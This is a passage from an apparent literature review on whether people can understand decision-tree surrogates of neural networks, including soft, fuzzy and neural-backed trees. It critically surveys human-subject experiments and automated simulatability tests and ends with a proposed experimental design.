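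All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model looked, not from how good its predictions were.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. The second experiment repeated this with prices closer to the US average. In the third, participants estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model. The fourth used only the two-variable model and tested whether a warning about unusual apartments would help.

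The experiment used those unusual apartments to test whether people notice a model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high.

The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

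| Outcome | Groups compared | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | Two visible variables and all other groups with a model | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not tested | not tested |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Two visible variables and eight hidden ones | no clear difference (0.06) | no clear difference (0.06) | no clear difference (0.09) | not tested |
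| Correcting the three-bathroom mistake | Visible and hidden models | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | no clear difference (0.01) | 0.37 worse, or 0.00 with a warning |

A two-variable model was much easier to predict when people could see its weights. But people who saw all the weights of an eight-variable model made larger errors in guessing its predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. Their own price estimates were also the least accurate among the groups given a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

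People who could predict the model's output did not follow it more closely, although they should have. For ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants' own estimates, so those who changed its prediction usually made it worse. The first experiment was large enough that the difference in how closely people followed the model is unlikely to exceed about a quarter of a standard deviation.

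People also said they trusted the visible two-variable model slightly more than the hidden eight-variable one. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, where it was not significant. Their decisions were the same with both models, which could not have been learned from a survey of their confidence alone.

The harm to error detection is harder to interpret because it appeared in only three of the four experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. They also suspect that people who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction stayed close to that number in their own estimate.

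The last two experiments fit the idea of distraction. In the third, people studied each apartment and estimated its price before they saw any weights, and the harm disappeared. It also disappeared in the fourth, when people read in a red message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. A bank could use either method with its loan officers, though a warning requires software that can recognize an unusual applicant.

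These were linear models, so the results may not carry over to trees. A path hides most of the tree from the reader, which might reduce the distraction but might also draw attention away from variables the path does not test. If a tree priced apartments by bathrooms and floor area, someone following a path would have no reason to look at the number of bedrooms.

### When people rate larger models as clearer

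In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models and say which was more understandable. The models came from three algorithms that learn trees and three that learn rules. The students generally found trees more understandable than rules.

Later papers disagree about what this study found on size. Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable, whereas Piltaver and colleagues say understandability fell as complexity rose. Both descriptions could be right if the students generally preferred smaller models but made exceptions. In their 2014 paper, Piltaver and colleagues add that the study's trees were simple and probably seemed less comprehensible because they contradicted what the students already knew.

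Fürnkranz and colleagues separate two meanings of "understandable" that a rating can mix up. A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. A tree that classifies every odorless mushroom as edible is very easy to apply, but a reader who knows that some odorless mushrooms are deadly won't accept it.

Their own experiment measured plausibility, and online workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules. This result does not contradict the response times in the other experiments, because a longer rule can be slower to apply and still be more convincing.

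Plausibility can even be a disadvantage in a surrogate. If the network relies on odor alone, an accurate surrogate will look too simple, and a reader who prefers a longer explanation will choose a less faithful one.

### Predicting which tree people will understand

A designer could choose between trees by measuring how well people understand them instead of counting leaves. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, for trees that teach people to recognize patients who may have cancer and need further tests. Such a tree needs enough rules to cover the useful medical knowledge, but not so many that they overwhelm the learner.

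Cohen Arbiv and colleagues trained people with different decision trees and found that comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree. They used these results to train a model that predicts how well people will understand a tree they have not seen. In new experiments with data on Crohn's disease, choosing trees with this model significantly improved both understanding and classification.

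This approach could help set the complexity penalty, Ω, in LIME's formula. A designer could use the predicted number of mistakes as Ω instead of assuming that every extra level makes a tree harder to read by the same amount. The prediction would need to be based on similar readers doing a similar task, since data-mining experts and students differed greatly in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment. Cohen Arbiv and colleagues taught people to classify patients themselves, so their model may not predict how well a person could use a tree to anticipate a network's decisions.

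### A surrogate tree for MsPacman

Experiments with people rarely use trees that imitate a neural network. One exception is *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, November 2026). The researchers trained networks to play MsPacman, a video game in which the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They recorded each network's moves in 1,000 games and trained trees to copy them. One tree scored almost exactly as many points as the network it imitated.

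Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to use this tree. Each person received information about four game situations and had to work out which move the tree would make in each. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The tree's inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network calculated from the screen. In the paper's worked example, the reader checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then checks features 7 and 11 against other thresholds, and arrives at move 7. Anyone can make these three comparisons, but they don't refer to ghosts or pellets, so a person could answer all four questions correctly without learning why the network turned left. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and plan to look for ones that do.

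The paper charts the participants' answers, response times and trust ratings but does not state average accuracy or time. The study did not compare the tree with a larger tree, another kind of surrogate or no explanation. It therefore can't show whether the tree's size helped people, even though Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The paper prints only the first three levels of each tree to keep it readable, but it measures fidelity and game scores on the full tree. A reader who follows the printed version correctly can still disagree with the full tree, and so with the network. The four questions also list features 2, 4 and 12, with values mostly in the thousands, while all feature values in the worked example are below 12.

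### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some studies, such as *ConSim*, instead have language models read the explanations and predict a classifier's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a language model can do well on this test while hardly using the explanation.

The researchers tested language models on classifiers that sort texts, for example by a person's profession or by the emotion expressed. Each classifier was right on half of the test inputs, so a language model that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time.

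On several datasets, language models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Even a language model that matches every correct answer has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%. Language models and classifiers probably find many of the same texts confusing.

Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four language models and lowered them with the fourth. The gains were clearest on difficult tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, where a language model has more trouble guessing the answer without an explanation.

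Researchers can try to prevent guessing by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1," but this creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label, for example that Class 1 meant "surgeon." It scored higher than every real explanation, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

The experiments did not include trees, but the same problem could affect a comparison of large and small trees. If a language model mostly ignores the tree, all sizes will get similar scores, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, using several language models, and including, as a control, an explanation that reveals only the labels.

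Participants can also answer from prior knowledge instead of using the model. In Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, a respondent who read that an animal had feathers could answer "bird" without looking at the tree. Lage and colleagues ruled this out by asking about fictional aliens, which participants knew nothing about beforehand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had some participants guess the model's predictions without seeing its weights, so the difference between the groups shows how much the weights helped.

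### From small models to networks

All these models were small. Piltaver and colleagues' largest tree had 11 leaves, while a full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves. On average, respondents did not rate any of the 11 trees as difficult to understand, so the experiment can't show how large a tree must be to become unreadable. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees.

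The participants were mostly students and online workers, and nothing important depended on their answers. An auditor would have more time and experience but would have to find faults that nobody had planted. A refused applicant would care more about the answer but might never have seen a decision tree. The experiments with invented aliens and familiar animals also leave out the possibility that an expert's knowledge may conflict with the model, a common difficulty in real work.

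Of the models that people read in these experiments, only the MsPacman tree imitated a neural network. Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues trained their models on apartment sales. Bastani and colleagues' surrogate imitated a random forest, and they checked most of their correct answers against that forest. Qian and colleagues, who used the MsPacman tree, counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, whether or not the network would have made the same move.

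This matters because a larger surrogate can be more faithful and still leave people worse at predicting the network. Suppose a small tree agrees with a network on 90% of loan decisions, and people follow it correctly 95% of the time. A larger tree agrees with the network on 96%, but people follow it correctly only 85% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, people predict the network correctly in 86% of cases with the small tree and 82% with the large one. (These figures include the few cases in which a reader's mistake cancels out the tree's.)

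If people followed the larger tree correctly 92% of the time, 89% of their predictions would be right, and the larger tree would be better. Choosing between the trees therefore requires knowing how quickly people's accuracy falls as a surrogate grows, which none of these experiments measured.

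## Studies of people using soft or weighted splits

Soft trees usually differ from standard trees in that their tests weigh several variables and their routing is probabilistic. Experiments with people offer little evidence about either difference, because researchers have mostly made the routing deterministic or replaced the weights with words before showing people the tree. No widely cited experiment appears to have given people a soft tree and a standard tree that imitate the same network.

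### A hardened tree and a small network

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to use three decision aids for CartPole, the pole-balancing task: a hardened soft tree, a hardened list of "if, else if" rules, and a small neural network. With each aid, participants worked out what the controller would do in five situations. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

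People rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and they finished significantly faster with them. Silva and colleagues show the average ratings and times only in a chart. Their Friedman's test, which ranks each person's times with the three models, gave a value of 26. The highest possible value for 15 people is 30, which occurs when everyone's times fall in the same order, so the pattern was very consistent. The paper does not report how many of the predictions were right, so people may have been quick with the tree and still made mistakes.

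The network had no activation functions, so it could only calculate weighted sums of its four inputs. Choosing the larger of two such sums, one for each action, amounts to a single weighted split. The study therefore comes close to comparing one-variable tests with a weighted test. People did worse with the weighted test, even though Silva and colleagues had reduced each weight to one of two values to make the arithmetic less frustrating. When participants saw the real network afterward, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

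But a network diagram looks very different from a tree, and the same sum might have been easier to use if written as a line of arithmetic. The study also did not test probabilistic routing, since every test in the tree had a yes-or-no answer. Hardening can change a tree's decisions, so a person who finds a hardened tree easy to read may not learn much about the soft tree it came from.

A larger study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), recruited 231 people online and compared trees with programs and two kinds of text. On average, people correctly predicted the agent's actions on 1.1 to 1.3 more questions with trees than with text, yet they preferred the text. People with little computer science experience did better with one of the texts than with the tree. The study compared formats, so it can't show whether a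 different kind of split would have helped them.

### Opinions about weighted splits

Papers on interpretability sometimes cite Hayete and Bienkowska for the claim that people prefer one-variable splits to weighted ones. Their paper, *GOTrees* (2005), uses decision trees to predict the standard labels biologists give to proteins, based on the domains each protein contains. A preference reported in that setting would be weak evidence of what loan applicants or auditors prefer.

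Other researchers give opinions on readability without testing them on readers. Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022), in *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning*, call splits on many variables "extremely hard to comprehend by humans" but consider splits on two variables readable. *Bivariate Decision Trees* also recommends two variables per split, arguing that the much smaller trees justify splits that are slightly harder to understand.

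A soft tree can be unreadable even with two variables. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree scored about 90% on a classification task with two inputs, compared with 58% for a standard tree and 61% for a hard tree with weighted splits. But the paper says the soft tree offers little or no interpretability. A weighted split on two variables has only three parameters, but this tree had over 400.

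Studies of people using linear models provide some indirect evidence about weighted splits. In the apartment experiments, a linear model was harder to predict when its eight weights were visible than when they were hidden. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) compared a shallow tree with a linear model as explanations of an image network. Participants seemed more satisfied with the tree, although they spent a similar amount of time on both. The two explanations looked very different, as did Silva and colleagues' aids, so the weighted sum may not be why participants seemed less satisfied with the linear model.

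### Neural-backed trees

A tree can also keep its weighted tests and name each one. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) did this with neural-backed decision trees, which replace the last layer of an image network. That layer normally has one list of weights for each class. The tree puts each class at a leaf and gives each higher node the average of the weights of the classes below it. At each node, it compares the image's features with the weights of the branches to give each branch a probability. Like Frosst and Hinton's tree, it predicts the class of the most probable leaf.

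The reader sees node names and percentages, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)," rather than the weights. WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, supplies the names, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal."

Wan and colleagues compared these paths with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's prediction. All their surveys used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The tree was 94.8% accurate on these photographs, compared with 95.0% for the original network.

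| Task | Saliency map | Tree path |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one misclassified image among three | 87 of 600 correct | 237 of 600 correct |
| Classify a blurred image, with both models' predictions | 167 of 600 agreed with the network | 312 of 600 agreed with the tree |
| Choose which explanation to trust | 34.1% of 374 | 65.9% of 374 |

In the first survey, people saw the explanations without the final predictions. Choosing an image at random would be right about 200 times in 600. People did only slightly better than that with the tree's path, and much worse than that with the saliency maps. Wan and colleagues emphasize that the tree's score was nearly three times that of the saliency maps.

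The survey hid the tree's last decision, where about 37% of its errors happen, so the task was partly impossible. If people guessed in those cases, they found the mistake in about 43% of the remaining cases, still not far above the 33% expected by chance.

Wan and colleagues chose blurred images on which the tree and the network disagreed. Each model was right on 30% of them, and both were wrong on the rest. Without help, people classified only 163 of 600 correctly. With both models' predictions and explanations, they got 255 right. They agreed with the tree almost twice as often as with the network. Wan and colleagues describe this as an improvement in trust, but the tree was no more accurate than the network on these images.

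The third survey used images for which both models gave the same answer. The preference for the tree's explanations was 65.9% overall and 73.5% on misclassified images.

The WordNet names given to groups of classes can also mislead. Wan and colleagues group classes by the similarity of their weights, so birds may end up with planes because both appear against the sky. WordNet has no suitable name for many such groups, and no names for visual properties such as the cylindrical shape that pencils and wires share.

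Wan and colleagues tested how well the nodes matched their names by giving them images of things the tree had not learned to classify. The node for animals and vehicles sorted 74.8% of these images correctly, but the node for placentals and vertebrates sorted only 54.9% correctly. Both did better than the original network. A reader who sees "placental" on a path might still reasonably expect the tree to recognize placental mammals, which this node barely does for unfamiliar species.

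None of the surveys compared the tree with another kind of tree. The explanations in the first survey included branch probabilities, but no group did the same task without them, so it is unclear whether the probabilities helped.

### Fuzzy trees

The tests in fuzzy trees are also expressed in words, but they can be much simpler. A test might be whether an applicant's debt is "high," and the answer is a degree between 0 and 1. As in Linero and Yang's trees, an applicant with debt slightly above the cut point goes mostly down the "high" branch and partly down the other.

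Li and colleagues point out that fuzzy splits make a tree more tolerant of errors. In a standard tree, an input that takes the wrong branch near the root can't return to the right one, whereas a fuzzy tree still gives the other branch some weight.

A fuzzy tree's label "high debt" sounds more natural than a probability curve, but readers may not know which amounts count as high. Someone with a large mortgage might call a debt of $10,500 low, even if the tree classifies it as high. Familiar words can also slow readers down, as named concepts did in Lage and colleagues' experiment. A fair test of fuzzy trees would have to check whether readers understand what "high" means in the tree, as well as whether they like the wording.

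### Displays for soft trees

The best-known display for a soft tree is Frosst and Hinton's pictures of its filters, which they did not test on readers. Shamir did not test the display in his 2025 implementation either. That display shows the variables with the largest weights, the probabilities of the splits, and a score for each class at the leaves. The scores are logits, so the reader has to convert them into probabilities. For example, if a leaf's scores for two classes differ by 2, the leaf gives the favored class a probability of 88%.

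Shamir also built a version in which each node receives the outputs of its parent and grandparent. A reader can no longer understand a test in this version from the input variables alone. The change did not improve the predictions: both versions had an average AUC of 0.87 on the clinical data. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and 1 is perfect.)

A designer can remove small weights from the model instead of hiding them. *Soft classification trees* (Amaldi, Consolo and Gandini) proposes a training method that reduces the number of variables in the tests and prunes the tree. A list of the remaining variables would then include every variable the model uses.

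The evidence is better for a display of standard trees. Estivill-Castro and colleagues tested parallel coordinates, a chart with one vertical axis for each variable. A line across the axes represents one case, and highlighted ranges show the tests on a path through the tree. The 104 participants worked in technical fields and had programming skills. Half used this chart, and the others used an ordinary tree diagram and a table of the case's values. Both groups judged whether a case would reach a particular leaf, for three cases in each of eight trees.

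| Display | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Tree diagram and table | 77.5% | 24.0 s |
| Parallel coordinates | 86.7% | 6.7 s |

Part of the gain probably came from the chart showing only the path to the leaf in question, whereas people with the diagram had to find that path in the whole tree. A diagram with the path highlighted might have worked nearly as well.

Each test in this experiment compared one variable with a sharp threshold. The chart might still suit soft one-variable tests, because it shows a case's distance from each threshold, which determines the probability of each branch. The highlighted ranges could fade at the edges to show where the routing is uncertain. Estivill-Castro and colleagues' software can also show a test on two variables as a rectangle between neighboring axes, but there is no equally simple way to draw a weighted sum of ten variables.

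### How to compare soft and standard trees

An experiment could separate the two differences by training four surrogates on the same network, two with one variable per test and two with weighted tests. In each pair, one tree would send each input down a single branch and the other would assign probabilities to the branches. All four would need to have the same fidelity on the same inputs and be shown to people in the same layout.

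Trees with equal fidelity will usually differ in size, as they do for the rule that compares income with debts. Someone choosing a surrogate needs to compare such trees, but the comparison can't show whether a weighted test is harder to read than a one-variable test. To find that out, the researchers would also need to compare trees of the same size, even if their fidelity differed.

If the screen shows the probability at every node and leaf, participants can copy the answer without understanding the tree. Researchers could avoid this by asking what the tree would predict if the applicant's debts were lower. They would also have to explain how the soft tree makes its prediction, because participants who don't know whether to follow the likelier branches or find the most probable leaf could give the wrong answer even if they understand every test.

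The researchers should compare the answers with the network's outputs as well as the tree's. They would also need many more answers than the 75 that Silva and colleagues collected for each aid. An experiment needs about 900 independent answers for each tree to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% correct.
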